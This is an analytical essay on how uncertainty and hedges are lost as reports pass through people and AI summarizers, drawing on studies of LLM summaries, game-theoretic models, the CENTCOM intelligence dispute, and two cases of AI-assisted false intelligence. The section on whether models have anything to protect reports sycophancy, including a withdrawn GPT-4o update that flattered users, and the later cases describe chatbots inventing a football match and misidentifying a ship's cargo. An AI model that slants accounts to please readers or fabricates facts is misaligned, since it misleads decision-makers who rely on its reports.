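Sometimes the overstatement is already in the text the model reads. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) used GPT-OSS 120B, an open OpenAI model, to rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result in different sections. In six of the journals, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, where authors usually explain the limits of their work. A model that can read only the abstract may therefore pick up too much certainty from it. Thelwall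 did not test any summaries, and only one model did the rating, but the pattern resembles that of the 2002 Iraq estimate, whose Key Judgments had fewer caveats than the full text.

### What happens to hedges

When a model shortens a witness's account, words such as "maybe" and "I think" can seem easy to cut. Wake, Tsugawa and Amagasa (2026), in *Effects of Transcript Compression on LLM-based Medical Misinformation Detection*, counted such words in transcripts of 74 long Japanese medical videos and in AI summaries of those transcripts. Conversational hedges, such as the Japanese for "might" and "I wonder", were about four-fifths less common per word in the summaries.

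Formal hedges, such as "it is considered that" and "not necessarily", became more common in the summaries, but not by enough to make up for the loss of other hedges. Words expressing certainty became rarer too, so the summaries did not simply become more assertive. The model seems to have turned speech into polished explanatory prose, which removed both hesitation and emphasis. Technical and institutional vocabulary also became more common, which may have made doubtful claims look more authoritative.

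The researchers then gave another model each video's title and description, plus either the full transcript or one of three shortened versions, and had it decide whether the video was medically sound or misleading.

| What the model read | Misleading videos it accepted (of 64) | Sound videos it rejected (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 1 | 6 |
| AI summary | 32 | 2 |
| Passages found by a search system | 14 | 3 |
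| Medical sentences copied word for word | 9 | 4 |

With the summary, the model accepted half of the misleading videos. But with the full transcript it rejected almost all the videos, including most of those that weren't misleading, so part of the difference may be that the summaries made it more likely to accept any video. Unlike Lee and colleagues, who restored missing context, Wake and colleagues did not restore the missing hedges to see whether the verdicts changed, so the missing hedges may not explain the difference. One researcher labeled all the videos alone, and the summarizer was a small model from 2024.

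Copying sentences word for word left hedges about as common as before, but in a sample of eight videos, this method missed 77% of the sentences it should have kept. A summary can therefore keep the hedges in the sentences it copies and still omit most of the important content.

Dropping conversational hedges from an incident report could be serious, because people normally use them to express doubt over a radio or telephone. A guard is much more likely to say "it might have been a drone, I think" than "the available evidence is inconclusive". But speakers also say "kind of" out of habit, so a good summarizer has to tell real doubt from a verbal tic. Counting words can't show whether it did.

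### How models put risk into words

Summaries also have to turn numbers into words, which raises Kent's problem again. Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, gave nine models sets of 100 probability estimates, presented as forecasts of floods, cancer and other events. Each model had to choose one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the forecast was. These differ, since a 30% forecast based on decades of records is more certain than one based on a hunch.

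The main score measured whether a model used stronger phrases for higher numbers, with 1 as the best score. GPT-5.4, the most capable model tested, scored 0.96 on likelihood and always used the same phrase when given the same figures again. Its phrases were on average 8 percentage points away from the meanings that experts had given them in earlier work, while the members of Kent's board differed from one another by much more. Most of the other models were small, and most did badly, tending to use phrases that overstated the likelihood.

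GPT-5.4 scored only 0.37 on expressing the certainty of the forecast, and no model scored above 0.40. All of them used the same few moderate phrases, such as "somewhat certain", whether the estimates were widely scattered or close together. Giving the models precomputed figures for the likelihood and certainty of each forecast did not help, so they evidently had trouble choosing the words rather than doing the arithmetic.

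The low scores partly reflect how Cerda-Mardini and colleagues set up the test. When they scored the models against the variance of the estimates, a more direct measure of spread, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57. They also marked models down for leaving some of the seven phrases unused, but even the most scattered forecasts had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and a person might not have used every phrase either. Still, when a model describes nearly every forecast as "somewhat certain", readers can't tell a firm estimate from a shaky one.

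A model summarizing an unclear transcript may also be unsure what happened. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether a model uses a given hedge to express the same level of confidence each time, even if people would use that hedge differently. To estimate a model's confidence in a statement, they had it answer the same question several more times and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the statement. They then averaged these confidence levels over all the statements in which the model used a particular hedge, such as "I think".

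Researchers measured the confidence behind the hedges of 13 models on 11 sets of questions. For GPT-5, the average confidence behind a hedge predicted the confidence behind it on new questions of the same kind with an average error of 0.11, on a scale from 0 to 1. The error rose to 0.26 on different kinds of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors varied less, at 0.08 and 0.12, but its hedges reflected such similar levels of confidence that they conveyed little.

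Most models ranked their hedges by confidence in much the same order from one set of questions to another, largely because they were more confident when they didn't hedge at all. When Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged statements, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A duty officer who reads "probably a drone" in a summary by such a model can reasonably infer that the model had some doubt, but shouldn't assume that "probably" meant more confidence than "possibly" would have.

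## Time pressure and the interests of those who report

Duty officers have to report before anyone knows much, and they usually have some idea of what their superiors want to hear. An officer who changes "it might have been a drone, I think" to "drone attack" may be responding to these pressures, or may simply be tidying the prose.

### First reports and corrections

American forces use urgent messages called OPREP-3 reports for events that may concern national leaders. The Air Force's rules normally give a unit 15 minutes to report by voice and an hour to follow up in writing. The unit must not wait for missing details, which it sends later. The Critic messages that the Marines at Phu Bai used in 1964 had a target of reaching the President within ten minutes. AI companies now also face legal deadlines for reporting some incidents, though these are much longer.

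A late warning of a real attack can do far more harm than a false alarm, so these rules make sense. But they also mean the first report will usually be the least informed, because its writer has seen only part of what happened, often under stress.

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when its crew mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. That day Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told reporters that the plane had been outside the commercial air corridor and descending toward the ship. Navy investigators later found from the ship's recordings that it had been inside the corridor and climbing. They thought that stress and an "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, because crew members who expected an attack had misread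 or misreported what was on their screens. The correct data was already on the ship when Crowe spoke, but the public did not receive it until nearly seven weeks later.

Leaders may act long before a correction arrives. In 1964, within five hours of the first report of torpedoes, President Johnson had agreed to retaliate. Even a correction that arrives in time may not fully replace the first version. In a 1994 study by the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message said a closet held oil paint and gas cylinders, and a later one said the closet had been empty. People who remembered the correction still used the paint and gas to explain the smoke and explosions. They did so less when the correction gave another cause for the fire, such as arson. So in the border example, "the tanker caught fire" would probably correct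 the first report better than "it was not a drone".

This *continued influence effect* is small on average. In 2020, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that false information still had an effect after correction, with a correlation of only 0.05. Corrections worked less well when the false information came from a credible source, when people had heard it several times, and when time had passed before the correction. All three are likely when headquarters issues a report, several relays repeat it, and the correction follows hours later. Corrections worked better when they came from the original source, which is a good reason to have the unit that sent the report also send the correction.

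Haste can also make people use information they have been told is false. In 1993, the psychologist Daniel Gilbert and colleagues had people read crime reports with false statements marked in red, then recommend prison sentences. Readers who could concentrate recommended about seven years when the false statements made the crime look worse and six when they made it look milder. Readers who also had to watch for certain digits recommended about eleven years when the false statements made the crime look worse and six when they made it look milder. In another experiment, hurrying the readers similarly affected how much they liked a student they read about.

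Two studies of doctors suggest that feeling behind schedule may harm accuracy more than working fast does. In 2016, Dalal ALQahtani and colleagues gave 42 hospital residents eight written cases and repeatedly told some of them they were behind schedule. Those residents scored 0.33 out of 1 for accuracy and took 96 seconds per case, while the others scored 0.51 and took 152 seconds. In a 2014 study, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some residents to be quick and others to be careful. Both groups got about 45% right, although the quick group spent 20 seconds less on each case. The comparison is only suggestive, because the studies used different cases and the time difference was smaller in Norman's.

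### Why bad news gets softer on its way up

William Read compared 52 pairs of managers and their subordinates in 1962, asking both about the problems the subordinate faced at work. The more a subordinate wanted promotion, the less the two accounts agreed, with a correlation of about 0.4. The link was stronger among subordinates who didn't trust their manager. Disagreement is an imperfect measure of concealment, since the manager may have heard about a problem and forgotten it. But that would explain the link with ambition only if managers listened less to ambitious subordinates, which seems unlikely.

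In 1974, Charles O'Reilly and Karlene Roberts tested this kind of filtering in three laboratory experiments. People playing roles in an organization chose which items to pass on. They tended to send favorable information upward and hold back unfavorable information, and they held back more when they did not trust the recipient.

People also hesitate to pass on bad news even when their careers are not at stake. In a 1970 experiment, Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser had student volunteers take a telephone message asking a stranger to call home about either good or bad news. When the stranger arrived, the volunteers were much more likely to say what kind of news it was when it was good. They had not caused the news and would probably never see the stranger again. Removing the threat of punishment would help, but some reluctance would probably remain.

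### How much an interested report can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a commander who is known to exaggerate can credibly report only which of a few broad ranges the truth lies in. If a minister subtracted a little from every report to correct for this, the commander would exaggerate more, and the minister would have to subtract more.

Suppose an incident's true severity, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability. The commander knows θ, and the minister chooses a response, a, after hearing from the commander. The minister wants the response to match the severity, but the commander wants it slightly stronger, by a bias b. Both dislike large misses much more than small ones:

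minister's loss = (a − θ)²

commander's loss = (a − θ − b)²

The minister can't check the report, and sending a false one costs the commander nothing. After each message, the minister chooses the midpoint of the range in which the commander would have sent it. At the border between two ranges, the commander must be indifferent between the two responses, or some commanders would do better by sending the other message. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, derives a rule for the borders from this condition:

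next cut-off = 2 × current cut-off − previous cut-off + 4b

If the bias b is 0.05, then 4b is 0.2. If we start from 0 and call the first cut-off x, the second is 2x + 0.2 and the third is 3x + 0.6. With three messages, the third cut-off must be 1, so x is 2/15 and the second cut-off is 7/15. With four messages, the fourth cut-off, 4x + 1.2, would have to be 1, which would make x negative. The minister can therefore believe at most three distinct messages.

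| Message | True severity | Minister's response |
|---|---|---|
| "Minor" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Serious" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "Grave" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

The ranges get wider toward the top because the commander is tempted to exaggerate. "Minor" is quite precise, since a commander who wants a strong response has little reason to say it falsely. "Grave" covers more than half the scale.

These three words still reduce the minister's expected squared error by 81% compared with hearing nothing. But the remaining squared error averages 0.016, and it would be only 0.0025 if the commander chose the response, so in this example the lost detail does more harm than the bias that caused it.

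The model assumes that the minister knows how biased the commander is, which is often untrue. It also has an equilibrium in which the minister ignores every message and the commander has no reason to send a useful one. It applies only to claims the minister can't check, so a commander who attaches the sensor log is no longer limited to three words.

### Chains of interested relays

Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, extended the model to reports that pass through several people, each with their own interests. They proved that if nobody randomizes, adding people to the chain can't improve the information that gets through, and their order makes no difference.

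Suppose the commander's reports now go through an adviser with a bias of 0.2. On hearing "minor", the adviser would want a response of about 0.27. That is much closer to the response to "serious" (0.30) than to the response to "minor" (0.07), so the adviser would change the message to "serious". The minister would expect this, so the three-message system would no longer work. A two-message system with a cut-off at 0.4 would still work, but it would remove 72% of the minister's expected squared error instead of 81%.

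An adviser who relays a commander's reports to a minister can help by sometimes randomizing. A commander with a bias of 0.3 can't tell the minister anything believable directly. Formulas in the *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2011) imply that some information gets through if the adviser has a slight opposite bias of −0.1 and randomly turns three-eighths of the alarming reports into calm ones. This makes the minister's two possible responses less extreme, so the commander has less to gain by exaggerating. However, it removes only 12% of the minister's expected squared error. Few advisers would deliberately randomize their reports, but Ambrus and colleagues show that a little uncertainty about the adviser's bias can have nearly the same effect.

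Kosenko (2020), in *Mediated Persuasion*, notes that in organizations such as the military and intelligence agencies, intermediaries can alter information or fail to pass it on. In his model, the sender and the intermediary commit in advance to how they will report, and the intermediary can only blur what it receives. The sender never gains from the intermediary's presence, but the receiver sometimes does, because the sender may reveal more to make up for the blurring.

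A second route to the minister can help more. In another example from the appendix, two advisers are so biased that either one, alone in the chain, would block the commander's message. But if the commander tells both and each reports separately, the minister can respond to any disagreement by assuming that nothing serious happened. Both advisers would hate that, so neither gains by lying alone. Separate reporting works only if the advisers can't agree on a story first.

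### The dispute over Central Command's reports

U.S. Central Command runs American military operations in the Middle East. In 2014 it began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and supporting the Iraqi forces fighting the group on the ground. Its intelligence analysts had to assess how well those forces were doing, which also meant judging their own command's work.

In May 2015, an analyst complained that senior intelligence officials were imposing a "false narrative" of Iraqi success through many small daily edits. The Washington Times (2015) relayed reports by NPR and The Daily Beast that more than 50 analysts supported the complaint. Sources told NPR that good news needed little evidence, while bad news needed extensive footnotes with the underlying data attached.

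The House Joint Task Force (2016) largely agreed with the analysts. It examined four campaigns in Iraq and found that Central Command's assessments were consistently more optimistic than those of other intelligence agencies, and usually more optimistic than events warranted. Senior officials had often used reports from troops in the field to overrule the analysts. No one the task force interviewed gave an example of field reports making an assessment more pessimistic.

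This is good evidence of a slant, but the inquiry was small. The task force interviewed ten people, spoke to the original complainant by phone, and received only some of the documents it requested. Its members were Republicans examining a war run by a Democratic administration. But they did not suggest that the White House had manipulated intelligence, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Republican House report says U.S. military manipulated intelligence on Islamic State* (2016).

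The Department of Defense Inspector General's investigators interviewed 120 witnesses under oath and searched more than 17 million files for the *Unclassified Report of Investigation on Allegations Relating to USCENTCOM Intelligence Products* (2017). They found no falsification and no "systematic or intentional distortion", but they also found that many analysts believed their leaders were distorting intelligence and that some had begun to censor themselves.

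The investigators confirmed that editors had changed "flee" to "leave" and "slow progress" to "deliberate progress". In one draft, Iraqi forces had "lost control" of a city, but in the final version they "ceded the severely damaged city center and repositioned troops in nearby neighborhoods". The Inspector General did not count such edits as distortion because they left the facts and the overall assessment unchanged. That seems too generous to the last edit, since a commander's decision on whether to send help could well depend on which version they read.

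To look for a pattern, the investigators took a random sample of 140 reports and compared the first draft with the final version wherever they could find both. In the table, "more optimistic" means that Islamic State looked weaker or the Iraqi forces looked stronger.

| What changed | More optimistic | More pessimistic |
|---|---|---|
| Overall tone on Islamic State (reports) | 5 | 9 |
| Overall tone on Iraqi forces (reports) | 8 | 6 |
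| Single edits on Islamic State | 30 | 15 |
| Single edits on Iraqi forces | 7 | 8 |

Over the whole period, only the first difference was statistically significant in the investigators' test, and it goes against the complaint. The 30 to 15 split was not significant. If the 45 edits were independent coin tosses, a split at least that uneven would happen only about 4% of the time, but they weren't independent, because several edits often came from the same report. The sample is too small and too mixed to settle the question.

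The comparison also couldn't detect bad news that never reached a first draft. One division leader told the investigators that after a three-star general has berated you often enough, you start looking for less inflammatory wording. An analyst who has learned this will write a draft that needs no softening, so the comparison will show no change. Read described this kind of filtering, as did O'Reilly and Roberts, and the Inspector General accepted that some of it had happened.

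The high standards of the intelligence director, Major General Steven Grove, may have made the problem worse. He preferred "high confidence" assessments and gave great weight to commanders in the field. When those commanders could not confirm intelligence, his staff sometimes left it out instead of including it with a caveat. Many of the commanders were training or advising the Iraqi forces, so they had an interest in those forces doing well. This could have made the reports too optimistic without anyone intending it.

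The Inspector General also defended a daily summary that, according to the complaint, called an Islamic State attack on Al Asad air base unsuccessful without saying that the attackers had got inside the perimeter before being killed. He agreed that describing the facts would have been more informative, but noted that other messages had given the full account. This defense is no stronger here than when Louis Giles made it for NSA's Gulf of Tonkin summaries.

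Some officials outside Central Command testified that they saw no difference between its assessments and their own, while others found its assessments somewhat more optimistic, though not unreasonable. One senior intelligence official said it tended to choose the "most aspirational side of the spectrum". The two inquiries suggest that the assessments probably had a moderate optimistic slant, but did not prove that it was deliberate. In his published response, Central Command's commander called the allegations "unsubstantiated" (CENTCOM, 2017). That is fair for the charge of intent, but a reader could easily conclude that nothing had been wrong with the reports.

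In a 2015 survey, 45 of 119 analysts and managers at Central Command said someone had tried to distort or suppress analysis in the face of persuasive evidence. At a hearing recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Department of Defense Inspector General Report* (2017), Central Command's new intelligence director said dissatisfaction in that survey was 41%, compared with an average of 23% across the military's combatant commands. A year later, under new leaders who met analysts regularly, it had fallen to 22%.

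### Whether AI models have anything to protect

A language model writing a summary has no career to advance and no superior to fear, which is a real advantage if ambition and fear cause most of the softening. But developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people often prefer answers that agree with them. A model can therefore learn to please its reader, a tendency researchers call *sycophancy*.

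In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses. The company said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had weakened the signal that limited sycophancy.

For summaries, the greater worry is that a model might infer what its reader believes and slant its account to match. Shomik Jain and colleagues tested something close to this in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. Models generally agreed with users more when given this context. A stored profile of the user had the largest effect, raising agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models' explanations also moved closer to the user's viewpoint, but only when the models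 could infer it.

Jain and colleagues tested models that have since been replaced, and did not test incident summaries. A model summarizing a fixed report has less room to agree with the reader than one giving advice or explaining politics. But it still has to choose what to include, and a minister's adviser who asks for "a summary of the drone attack" has already suggested what happened. The better prompt in Lee and colleagues' study told the model which decision the reader faced without suggesting the answer.

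A slant that changes with the reader would be harder to correct than a commander's. In Sobel and Crawford's model, the minister knows which way the commander's reports are slanted and can allow for it. A summarizing model that adapts to its reader might make an alarmed minister's summary more alarming and a calm minister's more reassuring. In the extreme case, each summary would only repeat what the minister already thought, and both ministers would feel that the evidence had confirmed their views.

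Concern for their careers can also make people more honest. *Peddling Influence through Intermediaries* (Li, 2010) includes biased intermediaries who also care about their reputations, and an analyst who expects distortions to be caught has a reason to report bad news accurately. An AI model lacks that incentive, though its developer may have it. But an organization can test a model in a way that the Inspector General could not test Central Command's analysts. It can have the model summarize the same report twice, once for a reader who suspects an attack and once for a reader who suspects an accident, and compare the summaries.

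## AI-assisted reports in military and police decisions

Language models now help write intelligence reports, and officials have acted on some of the models' mistakes. Journalists have reconstructed one such case in the US military. British inspectors and members of Parliament have investigated another in much more detail.

### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulating in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons program. The military prepared to intercept the ship. On September 18, CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed that the report was false and that AI had helped produce it.

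The case began with intelligence about the ship's manifest (its cargo list) from US Special Operations Command Pacific in Hawaii. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* recounts what happened next. A Special Operations Command analyst asked a chatbot about the intelligence. The chatbot combined open sources with secret signals intelligence and wrongly identified the material on board. The analyst used AI again to put this answer into the usual format for intelligence reports, then circulated the result. Officials examined the intelligence more closely only shortly before the operation was due to begin. They discovered that a chatbot had been involved and called the operation off.

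This account comes entirely from people CNN did not name. Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship* gives the number of sources for each claim. Four people said the military had moved to intercept the ship, two said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the cargo really was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to its questions. Four sources are stronger evidence than one, but they may have heard parts of the story from each other, and readers cannot check whether they did.

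CNN's story also changed as other outlets repeated it. The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* attributes one source's two quotations to two different people. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* says all four sources described the boarding party and the aircraft. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* calls the planned boarding an attack, and The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* describes the war that almost started as World War III.

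In most of the retellings the chatbot combined the open and secret sources, but The Indian Express reports that the analyst gave it both. The difference affects who was at fault. If the chatbot found the material itself, the analyst may not have known what its answer was based on. If the analyst chose the material, the chatbot misread evidence that the analyst had and could have checked.

The claim about a war is one person's judgment, and it may be too strong. In 1993 the United States accused another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting. However, China had consented to that search, and an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been much more dangerous. The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence officers can be wrong about a ship's cargo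 without using a chatbot.

### Whether the checks worked

One could argue that the existing checks worked, since nobody boarded the ship. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* takes roughly this view, calling the episode "merely a misuse of resources" because officials caught the error in time. Intelligence is often wrong, and commanders are supposed to look at the evidence again before using force. Here somebody did, and found both the mistake and how it had happened. In August 1964, the bombers took off before anyone had done that.

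But officials checked the report only after commanders had treated it as accurate and put aircraft in the air. None of the journalists who retold CNN's story explains what made officials look again. If a rule required it, the military has a working safeguard, though a slow one, but if somebody had a hunch, another team might have gone ahead. A ship also moves slowly enough to allow a second look, but many military decisions have to be made in minutes.

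We can also learn little from a single success about how often such checks work, because a false report that nobody catches doesn't become a news story about a close call. One of CNN's sources said similar AI errors had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence agencies. Nobody has published figures on how many of those errors officials caught before anyone acted, or at what stage. The episode is good evidence that going back to the sources can expose an AI error, but much weaker evidence that people can be relied on to do so.

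### The ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters

In the British case, the errors came out only after the decision had taken effect. On October 16, 2025, Birmingham's safety advisory group, which advises on sports grounds, recommended that no supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv attend its match at Aston Villa on November 6. The group was following the advice of West Midlands Police.

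The best account of that advice is *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), by Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales. Cooke drew on about 200 documents, 20 interviews and recordings of the meetings. He accepted that the match was high-risk and found no evidence that antisemitism had played any part in the police's recommendation. The Home Affairs Committee's parliamentary inquiry, *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), adds that police had intelligence in early September of calls in some local communities to "arm themselves" before the match.

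The police first planned to let the visiting fans attend. They changed their minds because of what they believed had happened in Amsterdam in November 2024, when there was serious disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax. On October 1 they discussed the disorder with Dutch commanders in a video call. Nobody recorded the call, and a West Midlands officer who took notes by hand threw them away after turning them into an email. Cooke therefore could not establish what the Dutch had said or how the officer had understood it.

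The silver commander, who was in charge of tactics, briefed the panel on October 7, and Cooke found that briefing broadly accurate. The panel's chair then asked for a "slightly more clear rationale". On October 10 the gold commander, who had overall charge, replied with a letter that contained several inaccurate statements. After the ban caused a public outcry, the chair asked for a full written report, which the panel considered on October 24. Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in that report.

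| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi last played in Britain against West Ham on November 9, 2023 | There was no such match |
| 5,000 Dutch officers deployed over several days | Dutch commanders said they had deployed 1,200 |
| Over 200 of the fans had links to the Israeli military | The police had run several sources together and stated the result as fact |
| 500–600 fans apparently targeted Muslim communities | Fans targeted individuals, in the city center and not in Muslim neighborhoods |
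| They tore down Palestinian flags | Official Dutch reports recorded three incidents involving flags |
| They seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | There was one report of an assault on one driver, and damage to other taxis |
| They threw innocent members of the public into the river | Someone threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer suffered hearing loss |

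Seven of these eight errors made the disorder, or the fans' part in it, look worse. Random errors would have gone in both directions. Cooke blamed confirmation bias, which resembles what Campbell called assimilation to the relay's own views. The police had also consulted only the Dutch. The Home Secretary told Parliament, in a statement carried by Westminster Brief, that they had not spoken to police in Greece, Ukraine or Denmark, where Maccabi had played more recently and more peacefully.

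The claim about the river reversed the roles of victim and attacker, as people did with the razor in Allport and Postman's experiment. The figure of 5,000 officers may combine two events. The Dutch commanders told inspectors that they had mentioned 5,000 officers in the call, but were referring to an Israeli national team match in Paris. The police's own records of the call put the Amsterdam figure at about 2,000. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, gave the Home Affairs Committee a different explanation, calling the 5,000 a "professional assumption".

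The police also misled people with an accurate statement. They told the Home Affairs Committee that the Dutch police would never want Maccabi to play in Amsterdam again. The Dutch police confirmed saying this, but explained that the reason was the confrontation between the fans and local people, not just the fans' behavior. Leaving out that explanation made it sound as if the Dutch police blamed only the fans.

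### What the AI system contributed

The match against West Ham never happened. An interviewee from the force told inspectors that the claim came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant that writes answers to questions. A search engine lists existing pages, which a user can check for any mention of the match, but an AI assistant can describe a match that no page mentions. A check of West Ham's results would have shown that the club played Olympiacos, a Greek team, that night.

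This error could not have caused the original ban, because it first appeared in the report for October 24, eight days after the panel's decision. It could have influenced only the panel's second review, which left the ban in place. It was probably also the least important of the eight errors, since a trouble-free match in London would, if anything, have been a reason to let the fans come.

Cooke traced only the invented match to Copilot, but the Home Affairs Committee later saw confidential evidence that some of the main claims about Amsterdam had also come from a Copilot query. The evidence also indicated that some of the questionable information in the October 10 letter, which reached the panel's chair before the ban, came from an AI search. The committee did not specify which claims these were, so it is impossible to say how much of the exaggeration began with the AI system and how much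 with the officers who relied on it. The officers also had official Dutch reports that contradicted several of the claims.

It is also unclear whether a faithful report would have changed the decision. An accurate summary would have described disorder by some Maccabi fans, a violent and antisemitic response from some local people in Amsterdam, and threats against the fans in Birmingham. The panel might have concluded that the fans needed protection, perhaps in a "bubble" that kept them apart from everyone else. It might also have banned them for their own safety, but then it would have based the ban on the risk to the fans, and the public would have been told so.

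Even investigators can blur the order of events. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced in August 2026 that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. It said the October 24 briefing had "underpinned the decision to ban Maccabi fans", but the panel had first made that decision on October 16. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. The IOPC has not yet decided whether anyone has a case to answer.

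### How the police lost track of the AI system's role

Guildford gave three explanations for the invented match. On December 1, 2025, he told the Home Affairs Committee that it came from "social media scraping" and denied that an AI search had produced it. On January 6 he said the police did not use AI and had found the match through Google. Six days later he wrote to the committee that it had come from Copilot, and he retired that week.

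The committee concluded that Chief Constable Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Someone had used Copilot without authorization, and the senior officers did not know at first. By January 6 others in the force knew, but nobody had told him. The committee still criticized his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity", since he had been asked about AI five weeks earlier. He was defending a claim without knowing where it came from, because that information had been lost in the reporting chain below him.

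### What is old and what is new

Most of these problems also occurred in 1964. The Marines at Phu Bai sent out an inference as though they had intercepted it, and NSA's analysts combined two separate reports into a misleading one. In both cases, the demand for more support came after a decision. When McNamara found NSA's third summary insufficient, NSA looked for proof, and when Birmingham's panel asked for a better rationale, the police made stronger claims. In the committee's view, the panel had given the force the chance to "harden" its evidence to the point of making false claims.

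Official formats are not new either, and the Marines' guess got much of its authority from being a Critic. But producing a document that looks finished now takes much less work. A standard intelligence report used to be some evidence, though never very strong, that an analyst had gone through the sources and chosen the words. A rushed or confused analyst would often write a rushed or confused report, and a supervisor could notice. A language model can put a bad guess into the same calm prose as a good one. The Maritime Executive notes that the report on the Chinese ship was formatted like any other. Ynet adds that commanders are used to trusting such documents, though nobody has shown that they would have doubted this one if it had looked rougher.

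The Birmingham report had a similar problem, even though a senior officer prepared it. It looked like checked intelligence, but some of its contents had never passed through the force's intelligence unit, and the officer in charge of intelligence for the match had no part in writing it. One officer told inspectors that the force had also based its main media messages on the report, so the errors spread into public statements.

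Practitioners in The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* point out that finished reports have always left out much of the analyst's reasoning, such as the alternatives considered and the doubts about sources, but a reader could usually call the analyst and ask. If a chatbot did the reasoning, the analyst may have nothing to add, and a reader who doesn't know about the chatbot won't think to ask what sources it used.

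People may also check a chatbot's answer less carefully than a colleague's. Defense One (2026) describes research at Wharton, the University of Pennsylvania's business school, in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and relied even on those they knew were wrong. The researchers called this "cognitive surrender". Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were especially likely to trust AI tools, according to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*. This is consistent with the case of the ship, but nobody has published that analyst's age or experience.

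The hidden AI system caused only some of the gaps in the Birmingham evidence. The worst gap arose because a person discarded the notes of an unrecorded video call. An AI assistant's answers could in principle be easier to trace than a conversation, if the user saves them and admits where they came from.

### The rules on AI-written intelligence

Several officials told CNN that, as of September 2026, the United States had no single standard for verifying what AI tools produce. According to Outlook India, they said different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. Another source said there was "no real guidance" on how keeping a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths when the military uses AI to choose targets.

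Intelligence agencies do have general rules for analysis. Intelligence Community Directive 203 sets nine standards that require analysts, among other things, to describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, and separate the underlying intelligence from their own assumptions and judgments. An analyst who followed them would have had to make clear that the cargo's identity was an inference, whether a person or an AI had drawn it. So the problem in the case of the ship may have been less a lack of rules than a lack of any way to enforce them. *Sustaining Decision Advantage*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, argues that the agencies designed these standards for a time when information was scarce and secret, and should update them.

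How to label AI-generated material is also unsettled. The Cipher Brief's *AI Is Speeding Up Intelligence, But Not the System Around It* reported in June 2026 that CIA analysts were still experimenting with how to validate and cite AI output. It listed as open questions how much confidence to attach to such material and how to distinguish it from human judgment. But Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* had reported in April 2026 that the CIA had already produced an intelligence report with no human involvement, and some AI-generated products now reach senior policymakers with very little human involvement.

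The Pentagon has meanwhile pushed to adopt AI quickly. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth published a strategy to give the department's three million civilian and military personnel access to AI models at all levels of classification, and promised to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers". Some intelligence officials told CNN that the rapid adoption of AI was putting analysts under pressure to produce and share reports faster. The Pentagon also uses AI to write reports that Congress requires, and *Pentagon boasts of using AI to write reports mandated by Congress* (2026) found it unclear how anyone checks them for accuracy.

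In England and Wales, most decisions about police AI have been left to individual forces. A government factsheet, *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2026), says that chief officers have done most of this work from their own budgets. The inspectorate's final report on the Birmingham case, published in September 2026, recommended national guidance. Police Professional's *Government must review public safety at events, says inspectorate* (2026) summarizes the report's proposals. The College of Policing, which sets professional standards, would extend its intelligence guidance to cover AI, and chief constables would have to introduce robust quality checks for AI-assisted intelligence. Separate guidance, due by the end of 2026, would tell members of safety advisory groups to declare any use of AI and have a person verify its output.

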